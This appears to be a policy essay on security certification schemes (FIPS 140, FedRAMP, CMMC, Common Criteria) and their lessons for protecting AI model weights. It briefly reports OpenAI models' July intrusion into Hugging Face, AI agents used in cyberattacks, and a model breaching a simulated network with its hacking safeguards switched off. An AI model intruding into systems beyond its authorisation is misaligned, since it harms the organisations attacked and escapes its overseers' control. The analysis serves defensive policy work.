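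Even with a shorter queue, validation is slow compared with software releases. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected validation before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). At the end of November, NIST was still resolving comments on the module. A company that releases an update every month would have shipped six newer versions by then.

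NIST has tried several ways to shorten the wait. In 2024 it offered provisional validation to modules submitted before January of that year, but Lawlor judged that this helped little. He estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. In October 2025 he reported that NIST would give some modules, such as Level 1 software, a faster and more focused review, and that it hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026.

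NIST is also automating the process. NIST staff and their partners acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. In their system, laboratories submit test evidence in a standard, structured format. NIST put a demonstration server online in 2025 and scheduled a presentation of its adoption plan for April 2026, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026). Celi and colleagues were still describing a laboratory demonstration that month, so the shorter reviews probably did more than automation to reduce the queue.

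NIST set 22 September 2026 as the expiry date for every certificate under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. A single date stops buyers from relying on an old examination forever, but a module does not become weaker just because its certificate expires, and the date does not depend on how fast a particular module or its attackers change.

### Inspections, reports over a period and continuous monitoring

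A SOC 2 Type 2 report is better evidence of a company's habits than a point-in-time certificate, because the company cannot just prepare for a single visit. But the audited period is over before any customer reads the report. OpenAI's latest audited period ended just before its models' July intrusion into Hugging Face. Companies often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", a self-attestation by managers that nothing important has changed since the audit.

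FedRAMP tries to keep its evidence current. Under its older rules, a cloud provider scans its systems for known flaws every month, and an outside assessor returns every year. Under a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, providers show that they meet stated security outcomes, such as having every user log in by a method that resists phishing. They automate as many of the checks as they can and share the results with agencies in machine-readable form. The assessor must judge whether the checks are sound, as well as whether the provider passes them.

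Mistakes don't last as long when checks are more frequent. If someone misconfigures a server at a random moment and the next check always catches it, the mistake lasts six months on average under an annual inspection. It lasts about 15 days under a monthly scan and half an hour under an hourly check.

### HAWK

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a website or message is genuine. Its designers, including a Leiden University researcher, wanted it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). They entered it in a NIST competition for new standards, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

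Then one Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a much better attack while working with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and running the model cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same grid correspond. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible if it could be found efficiently, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry, and the model found one. For the smallest keys, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but they would have to be twice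 as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK had never been certified or deployed. The competition exists to find flaws at this stage, and late failures happened before AI could find such flaws. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Assurance also seems to last longer when a design has received more scrutiny. Anthropic's model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the full cipher, which researchers have studied for decades, remains unbroken.

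The discovery didn't change HAWK's design, so the reviewers had overestimated its strength all along. The claim that nobody knew a better attack was true until the discovery. FIPS 140 Level 4 rests on the same kind of claim. A buyer needs to know the date of such a claim, and someone has to keep watching for new attack techniques.

Confirming a new attack can take longer than finding it. The model devised its attack on the weakened AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If a certification body received a similar report about a certified chip, it would have to decide what to tell the chip's users while the report was still being checked.

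### Faster attacks on ordinary mistakes

Most attackers don't need new mathematics. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents with software designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

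On this evidence, certifying basic good practice is still worthwhile, but a lapse between checks has become more dangerous. The NCSC's example was a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Suppose an administrator leaves such a key exposed for six months, until the next audit, and attackers are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it before the auditor does is 22% if they take two years on average, and nearly 100% if they take a week. A daily check would leave the key exposed for about half a day, which cuts the chance to 7% for attackers who take a week on average.

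On 1 December the NCSC said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The UK's AI Security Institute had built the network without planting a flaw in it, but no security team was watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than the institute intended. The test therefore doesn't show that a model could steal from a well-defended AI developer.

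RAND's SL1 attacker has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five attempts at this attack at the median cost. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so a hobbyist could not simply buy the same attack. But the NCSC expects openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027. A developer could then have every SL1 measure from RAND's 2024 list in place and still fail to stop someone with an SL1 budget. A certificate based on these levels would have to state which year's attackers it assumes, and someone would have to keep revising the list of measures.

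### What changes slowly and what changes weekly

Suppose each change a developer makes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a certified requirement without anyone noticing. After *n* changes, the chance that the requirement still holds is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 90% after about 105 changes. If 90% is the lowest acceptable figure, reviews can be no further apart than the time the developer takes to make 105 changes.

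| Part of the developer's security | Changes a year (invented) | Time to make 105 changes | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and physical barriers | 10 | 10½ years | Inspection every few years and after building work |
| Chips and network equipment | 100 | About a year | Yearly, with tests of new deliveries |
| Staff who can reach the weights | 500 | 11 weeks | Quarterly, and whenever someone joins or changes role |
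| Access rights | 10,000 | 4 days | Daily automated comparison with the approved list |
| Code and cluster settings | 100,000 | 9 hours | Automated check of every change |

A yearly audit suits the hardware in this example, but for code it would come about a thousand times too late.

The arithmetic counts all changes equally, although opening a new cluster can invalidate more of a certificate than thousands of small edits. It also leaves out changes the developer did not make. An employee who passed vetting in January may be deep in debt by June, and no system will have recorded it. Attackers also improve, so an evaluator could not really leave a building unchecked for ten years. The NCSC's advice suggests revisiting the assumed attacker at least once a year, even if nothing in the building has changed.

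*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. A finding about weight protection might lapse when the developer copies the weights to a new cloud host, or when a researcher publishes an attack on the chips that protect them. This seems better than a fixed expiry date because it responds to new attacks as well as to changes in the system. However, someone other than the developer must decide when an assumption has failed.

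### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation can provide fresh evidence every time a program starts. A processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that uses attestation to decide which machines may decrypt a model. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure that the customers control. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the check works like this:

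1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the conditions that a machine must meet.
2. The customer's machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, so that it cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to the fingerprint of the running software.
4. The broker checks the signatures, whether the evidence is fresh and whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind it.
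5. If everything matches, the broker sends a decryption key that only the checked software can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A customer therefore cannot show an inspector the approved software and then run something else, because the other software would have a different fingerprint and would not receive the key. The developer can also withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights that a thief had already decrypted and copied.

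The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's software as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

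More fundamentally, the broker cannot distinguish a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind, and OPAQUE cites their work without claiming to have solved the problem. After such a theft, the checks would continue to pass until someone noticed and revoked the key. Attestation is good at detecting changed software, but it cannot detect that attackers' methods have improved.

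A matching fingerprint also shows only that someone approved the software. If a developer changes its code every week, someone has to examine each new version and approve its fingerprint within the week. Patching conflicts with certification for the same reason, but weekly changes leave much less time for review.

### Measuring what is easy to log

A sceptic might object that automated evidence is biased towards what computers already record. Software can count unpatched machines and copies of the weights that only one person approved, but it cannot easily detect whether the second approver read the request or whether someone is bribing an administrator. A thief who uses valid credentials may leave an ordinary log. Once a certificate depends on the recorded numbers, the developer also has a reason to improve those numbers and neglect everything else. A live display that shows no problems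 could even mislead a reader more than an old audit report, whose date warns that it may be outdated.

Brundage and colleagues' division of labour partly answers this objection because it reserves in-depth reviews for governance and safety culture. If software compares access lists every night, evaluators can spend more time interviewing staff and attempting break-ins. But this works only if someone keeps paying for the evaluators. A company that has just bought an expensive monitoring system will probably ask why it also needs the visits, and if it succeeds in dropping them, the sceptic's objection will hold.

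Evaluators can also attack the monitoring. They could copy a dummy weight file out of a cluster by a route the developer's logs may not cover, and time how long the alarm takes. If the alarm comes after three hours, they have measured how long a real mistake might last. If it never comes, they have found something the monitoring does not record.

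## Voluntary schemes, purchasing conditions and legal duties

An evaluator can plant a dummy weight file in a developer's cluster only if the developer agrees or is compelled to allow it. Some organisations go through security checks by choice, some because a large customer won't buy from them otherwise, and some because a contract or law requires it. These reasons affect how many take part and how demanding the requirements can become before companies stay away or lobby for relief.

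### Joining by choice

Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security scheme, dates from 2014. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who has access, and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, a company completes a self-assessment questionnaire and a certification body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit by the certification body.

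Companies obtained 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, equal to 3.26% of the number of UK businesses with employees, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses government counts. The true share of businesses certified is probably a little lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

| Size of business | Standard certificates, as a share of businesses | Plus certificates, as a share of businesses |
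|---|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 52% | 26% |
| 50 to 249 | 24% | 10% |
| 10 to 49 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Under 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| All with employees | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The share was 2.72% a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, half of British employers would hold a certificate in about 15 years. Between 85% and 90% of certified companies renew, so the problem is getting companies to join. Two-thirds of those that join stop at the standard certificate.

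Even this scheme is only partly voluntary. CyberSmart calculates that about 29% of certificates were required by someone else, such as a customer, regulator or insurer. Government contracts alone accounted for 11%. Another 40% went to companies that wanted to give their customers confidence, and some of those customers had probably hinted that they wanted certification.

The American electricity industry had a different problem with voluntary rules. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up a body now called NERC to run them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards, which it had no legal power to enforce.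 On a shared grid, one company's failure can cut off power to its neighbours. Investigators traced the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, partly to an Ohio utility that had broken several of the voluntary rules.

NERC itself then lobbied Congress for the power to penalise companies. The public could learn little from high membership about whether companies were following the rules they had signed up to, and nobody seems to have had a reliable figure for compliance across the grid before 2005. An uptake figure for a voluntary scheme therefore needs to be published with the number of members that meet the rules.

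### Refusing to buy anything else

The US government first tried to use its buying power in 1987. A national policy, which officials called "C2 by '92", gave agencies five years to bring shared computers up to class C2, one of the lower Orange Book grades. It covered only computers that held classified or sensitive information and had users with different permissions. A C2 system makes each user log in individually, controls who may open which file and keeps a record of what users do.

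Many vendors submitted products for evaluation, but most agencies did not buy them. Industry support for the Orange Book then petered out, according to Nextgov's *Facing the bottom line*. Evaluations were so slow that an agency wanting a current computer had good reason to buy an unevaluated one. The policy set a deadline for agencies but did not make vendors confident that anyone would enforce it.

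A stricter rule, in effect from July 2002, required agencies to choose evaluated products when buying commercial security products for national security systems, meaning those used for intelligence, military command and similar work. Agencies could ask for a deferral case by case. Nextgov reports that a year after the Defense Department adopted the Common Criteria requirement, only a handful of vendors had certified products. Experts explained that even the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together were too small a market to justify the expense, and civilian agencies showed no sign of joining them.

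More vendors sought certification later, but few sought high assurance levels. Route Fifty's *Under attack* counted 186 validated products in about 2007, of which 128 were at EAL1, EAL2 or EAL3, 53 were at EAL4, and five were higher. A vendor needed the certificate to make a sale but usually gained little from a higher level. "We're just going through the motions," said Wesley Higaki, the director of product certification at Symantec, which sold security software.

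FedRAMP, which began in 2011, applies the same kind of pressure to cloud services. Its requirements rise with the damage a breach could do, so a provider of law enforcement systems faces stricter ones than a provider of public websites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2019 that agencies' authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in two years, counting a service once for each agency that used it. But 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed also used services that had not gone through the programme, and one agency used 90 such services.

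The agencies broke their own government's rule partly because certification was slow. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP struggled to handle the growing number of applicants, and that some agencies responded to the delays by using uncertified services. Threatening not to buy an uncertified product works only if the buyer can do without it until it is certified.

### Contracts and laws

Few shops can do without card payments, so few can refuse the contracts that impose PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. In late 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each of their larger merchants that had not shown it complied. By Visa's count, more than three-quarters of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied by the end of 2007. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, took 12 years to reach half of Britain's large employers.

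The card companies got this uptake without weakening the standard. PCI DSS has 12 main requirements, many of them detailed, though a company can use a different measure if it shows that it achieves the same objective. But the checking was weak, as Rahaman and colleagues found when all six scanning services certified their flawed shop. Fines gave merchants a reason to get a certificate, but one from a lenient scanner ended the fines as well as one from a strict scanner.

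In electricity, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave NERC the enforcement power it had asked for, under the supervision of a federal regulator. NERC's standards, which had been voluntary, became binding in 2007 on the companies that ran the main grid, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

Power companies could still choose how much of their business the new cybersecurity rules covered. Each company decided which of its own power stations, substations and control rooms were critical, and the rules mainly protected the computers those sites depended on. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified even one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria, such as a power station's size. The industry also continued to draft the standards. A 2019 GAO review, cited by Mitch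 and colleagues, found that the standards still did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, is much broader, covering most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from children's toys to operating systems. The act set September 2026 as the date when makers must start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, and December 2027 as the date when most other duties begin. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

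Legislators avoided a shortage of evaluators by requiring few evaluations. The European Commission expected about 90% of products to fall into the default category, in which makers assess their own products. Outside assessment is required mainly for listed products that matter more to security, such as firewalls. The act will therefore cover nearly all products on paper, mostly through self-attestation. American defence contractors worked under a similar arrangement for years.

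### How the Pentagon came to distrust self-attestation

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material, such as technical drawings, that the government has not classified but does not want made public. Since 2017 these companies have had to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which RAND later included in its SL3 list. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes how the government mostly let contractors report their own compliance.

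In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Mitch and colleagues list missing multifactor authentication (proof of identity besides the password), poor handling of known software flaws and inadequate protection of the sensitive information itself. In 2022 the inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all ten in breach. Both samples were very small compared with the total of 200,000 companies, but ten failures out of ten would be very unlikely if most research contractors were complying.

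Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework, and the Pentagon set up CMMC in 2020. Contractors complained about its complexity and about the cost of outside assessments, so in November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out the three levels in the version that became final in October 2024:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
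|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private organisation every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 | Government assessors, every three years |

The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) explains that the rule had force because contracting officers could not award a covered contract to a company without a current passing result. The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. Requirements for self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow a year later and government assessments in November 2027, and the full scheme was to apply to all covered contracts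 from November 2028.

There were far too few assessors. In the 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment at Level 2 every three years, or about 25,500 assessments a year. By late 2025, according to CSIS, there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If they worked in teams of three, each team would have had to assess about 121 companies a year, or roughly one every two working days. The phased rollout would have spread out the early demand, but experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors.

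Larger contractors added to the demand. CSIS says they required Level 2 from small suppliers whose work involved no controlled information, in case they needed to share some later. This was sensible for each contractor, but it put companies that the Pentagon had expected to stay at Level 1 in the queue.

GAO found that the Pentagon had not worked out how it would handle a shortage of private assessors. Officials said leaders could issue waivers. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that issuing too many would defeat the purpose of verification.

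The quality of the assessors was also in doubt. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) made ten recommendations for improving how the Pentagon approves assessment organisations. According to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*, the auditors concluded that officials had not effectively carried out the checks meant to confirm that these organisations were eligible. Approving organisations faster would have eased the shortage of assessors but made the doubts about their quality worse.

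### The suspension of 2026

On 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were to begin, the Pentagon suspended them. The Pentagon blamed "prohibitive compliance costs, severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity, and complex regulatory timelines" in its announcement, which Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) quotes. The suspension also covers government assessments at Level 3. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the government will carry out some assessments of its own, according to *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a press release from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new secondary name).

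Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, had complained most about cost. Published estimates suggest that assessors' fees were a small part of that cost. The Pentagon estimated that an initial Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that speaks for small firms, put the total cost at up to $593,800 for a company that needed outside certification and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself.

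On those figures, about two-thirds of the cost remains without an outside assessor. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies may differ in other ways. But it fits CSIS's account that critics confused the price of an assessment with the larger price of the security contractors should have had since 2017. A company that had been attesting to controls it did not have would find certification very expensive, because it would have to buy those controls.

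A different complaint was that the rule could protect incumbents. A company bidding for its first defence contract has to pay for new systems and an assessment before it knows whether it will win anything, while an established supplier with a compliant network doesn't. CSIS suggests loans and grants, which several states already offer, to help new entrants without dropping the outside check.

The suspension has lasted beyond the 60 days that the Pentagon gave its reform task force. On 3 September an acquisition memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts, MeriTalk reported. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. By late October the task force had outlined some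 short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Seven years after the first audit, the Pentagon is again relying mainly on contractors' own reports. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes record-high self-assessment scores among contractors who doubt that their scores are right. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, told the Pentagon that self-attestation had already failed. It would lose its role if the Pentagon agreed with the critics, but the audits of 2019 and 2022 support its claim.

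### What the US health department found

A US law called HIPAA requires health providers and insurers to protect patients' electronic records. It covers more than a million organisations. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on their self-assessments and seldom audited anyone unless there had been a complaint or a breach.

When the department began to audit a sample of organisations without waiting for complaints, it found that many of them lacked basic safeguards, as Mitch and colleagues report. Its account of the 2016–2017 audits covers 166 providers, insurers and similar bodies and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the 166 had substantially met their duty to analyse the risks to their electronic records, the step that all the other safeguards are supposed to follow from.

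These organisations had been under a legal duty for more than a decade. The duty gave the scheme complete legal coverage, but without audits nobody knew how little it was achieving. The department could not keep auditing at the scale the law implied. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. In 2024 its inspector general found that the audits had checked only eight of 180 requirements, so an organisation could pass with almost any weakness outside those eight.

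### Strict rules or many members

| Scheme | Pressure | Who took part | What happened to the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Mostly voluntary | 3% of UK employers | Five basic controls; most holders choose the lighter check |
| Electricity before 2005 | Voluntary | Members of the industry body | Some members did not follow them |
| Evaluated products, from 2002 | Buying rule | 186 products by about 2007 | Most vendors chose lower levels |
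| FedRAMP | Buying rule | 926 authorisations by 2019 | Kept in three tiers; agencies went around them |
| PCI DSS | Contract, with fines | Over three-quarters of the largest US merchants by 2007 | Detailed; checking often weak |
| Electricity after 2005 | Law, with fines | Every company running the main grid | Companies at first chose what counted as critical |
| CMMC | Buying rule backed by regulation | Outside checks suspended before they became general | 110 controls kept; outside check dropped |

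Nobody designed these schemes as an experiment, and the industries differ in many ways besides the pressure on them. Mitch and colleagues, who studied most of the American ones, could not say which approach gives the best security, because the organisations covered publish so little about how well they are protected. The figures do support the more limited conclusion that there is a trade-off between strictness and uptake when members can leave.

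Suppose 1,000 companies each expect a certificate to bring in $100,000 of business, and the cost of meeting the requirements varies evenly among them from nothing to $200,000. The 500 companies with costs below $100,000 join. If stricter requirements then double every company's costs, only 250 stay. The stricter scheme prevents more harm overall only if it more than doubles the protection of each member. The companies that leave are also the members with the most work to do, so they probably have the worst security.

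A legal duty keeps those companies in the scheme, but someone has to check them all. When evaluators are scarce, a regulator can delay the requirement, as the Pentagon did, or check very little, as the health department did. It could also pay for more evaluators, but none of these regulators managed that in time. Private firms hesitate to train evaluators for a rule that might never take effect, and the suspension of CMMC has just hurt the firms that trained them early, so the next mandate of this kind may start with even fewer evaluators.

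A mandate can also go out of date while everyone complies with it. After 2007 the Department of Homeland Security regulated chemical plants that held dangerous quantities of certain substances, to prevent theft and sabotage. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and let each plant propose its own way of meeting them, which is supposed to help standards age well. Plants and inspectors also needed guidance on what would be good enough, which the department published in 2009. GAO found in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and Mitch and colleagues note that some plants considered it no longer relevant to them.

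Congress then let the legal authority for the whole programme expire in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce it. A voluntary scheme with outdated requirements gradually loses members, which gives its managers a warning, but chemical plants had to follow the old guidance until the law lapsed. Ten years would be far too long to leave guidance on weight protection unchanged.

### A handful of very large developers

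Some of these difficulties would shrink if a scheme's members were five or ten AI developers. The evaluator's fee would hardly matter, since even the Small Business Administration's highest cost estimate for CMMC is less than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. A regulator would also need far fewer than 25,000 assessments a year, though each would require people with much rarer skills.

Another reason for developers to avoid a strict scheme is that the measures needed for RAND's higher levels slow research. If these measures took up 5% of researchers' time, a project that would have taken ten months would take about 16 days longer. A company that fears a rival will release a better model in those 16 days may value them at far more than any assessor's fee. Loans or grants of the kind that CSIS suggests for small contractors would not shorten the delay.

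Under a voluntary scheme, the first developer to join would bear this delay alone, so it would probably seek a certificate that excludes its research network. A legal duty would slow all developers, and Mitch and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to hold back on security if they trust that their peers face the same standards. That trust would cover only companies subject to the law. An American developer could still object that its Chinese competitors are not, just as small contractors objected that certification would delay supplies to the armed forces.

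Voluntary schemes also tend to disclose less than a law can require. The US health department publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its enforcement actions online. A voluntary scheme that published its members' failures would lose members, so it would tend to list only those that passed. AI developers can object that publishing their weaknesses would help thieves. A law could meet that objection by requiring them to give the details to a regulator and making only the overall result and date public.

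Government agencies want to use the best models and could make security a condition of buying them, which would be a middle course between a voluntary scheme and a legal duty. Mitch and colleagues include a FedRAMP-style authorisation among their options for AI developers. But FedRAMP assesses only the service that an agency buys. A developer could protect the government's copy of a model well and leave the copy in its research cluster less protected, and a thief would then steal the less protected copy. To prevent this, the government would have to make its purchases conditional on how the developer protects every copy, including copies of models it has no plans to buy. A developer that earned most of its money elsewhere might decline, as most software vendors did in 2003.

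The government would also find it hard to carry out a threat to exclude a company. The Pentagon has 200,000 suppliers, yet it suspended outside assessments partly because it feared losing some of them. If only a few companies make the most capable models, excluding one would deprive agencies of a large share of those models, and the agencies would soon ask for waivers.

Nuclear power is a closer match in numbers, with plants at roughly 50 US sites. An operator cannot run a reactor without a licence, so it cannot avoid the rules by giving up a customer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to report performance figures and security events, and sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. It can also change or suspend a licence, so it has penalties short of permanent closure. With so few sites, it can get to know each one. But a reactor changes little from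 year to year, and its operator doesn't fall behind competitors while waiting for an inspector. A licensing body for AI developers would have to approve changes within days, or developers would complain that it was too slow, as agencies did about FedRAMP.

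## What happened to certified products

Forcing companies into a certification scheme is worthwhile only if the certificates are good evidence of security. One way to check is to look up certified products in public records of security flaws. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) did this on a large scale for Common Criteria. Its software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the study of flaws left those out.

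### Looking up 5,356 certificates

Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University gathered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They compared these with NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists published flaws and the products they affect. The two sources name products differently, so their software matched products by maker, version and similarity of name. They checked the matches for 100 products by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

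Of the 5,356 certificates, 362 (7%) covered a product with at least one recorded flaw. But the software found only 684 of the products in the database, and 53% of those had a flaw. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the true rate, because a product missing from the database may have no flaws or only unreported ones, and a product often enters the database only when someone reports a flaw in it.

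About 41% of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate, and the other 59% became public afterward. The laboratory could have looked up the earlier flaws, but the certified version may already have fixed them, and the public documents usually don't show whether it did. The most common types of mistake, such as letting a program write outside its allotted memory, were much the same as in uncertified open-source software.

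Products with stricter certification tended to have slightly less severe flaws, but barely fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that products with a higher grade tended to have fewer or less severe flaws.

| Grade for | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
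| Vulnerability analysis, including test attacks | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over product versions and components | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The grade accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in how products rank on severity (the square of the largest correlation is 0.12). Janovsky and colleagues call the severity results strong, but most statisticians would call them modest. The evaluation itself may not cause the difference, since a company willing to pay for a higher grade may write more careful software anyway.

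These correlations exclude smartcards. Only 23 smartcard certificates matched a recorded flaw, and all 23 matches came from two flaws, because the smartcard industry doesn't normally report flaws through this database. Nearly all certified smartcards are at EAL4 or above, so including them would have made the high levels look safer than they are.

Products seldom seem to lose their certificates because of a recorded flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a recorded flaw. They also read 25 maintenance updates issued after a flaw had appeared. These documents extend a certificate to a slightly changed version of the product. In one case, the vulnerable feature stayed in the product and users were told to keep it switched off. Another update, issued three years after certification, covered fixes for three flaws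 that had been public before the original certificate. Several classified the flaw as outside the scope of the certificate and gave the reasons only in an unpublished report.

### ROCA

The best-documented failures come from researchers who broke particular products. These are five of them:

| Product and flaw | Certificate | How long the flaw went unnoticed | Relation to the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
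| Infineon chips (ROCA, 2017) | Common Criteria EAL5+; FIPS 140-2 | At least five years | New attack, though the keys showed a pattern |
| STMicroelectronics security chip (TPM-Fail, 2019) | Common Criteria EAL4+; FIPS 140-2 | About a year after a 2018 certificate | Known type of attack, missed |
| Infineon chips (EUCLEAK, 2024) | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels | 14 years | Known type of attack, missed |
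| Taiwan's citizen cards (2012) | Chip: Common Criteria EAL4+. Card: FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | About five years | Chip: missed. Card: partly outside the certified mode |
| Encrypted USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Unknown | Outside the certified module, according to NIST |

ROCA affected RSA keys, which people use to sign documents and decrypt messages. An RSA key starts from two large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes their product, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work back from the product to the primes. Software normally finds a prime by picking random numbers until one passes a test, which is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library saved time by building each candidate from a formula, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, reconstructed as:

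*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first 39 primes for the shortest keys and of more primes for longer keys, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime should come from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers. But *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62, so the formula can produce only about 2⁹⁹ numbers.

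Nemec and colleagues adapted a known mathematical method to search this smaller pool. Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes at most three months on one processor core. A 2,048-bit key takes at most 100 years on one core, or a month on 1,200 cores. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the device.

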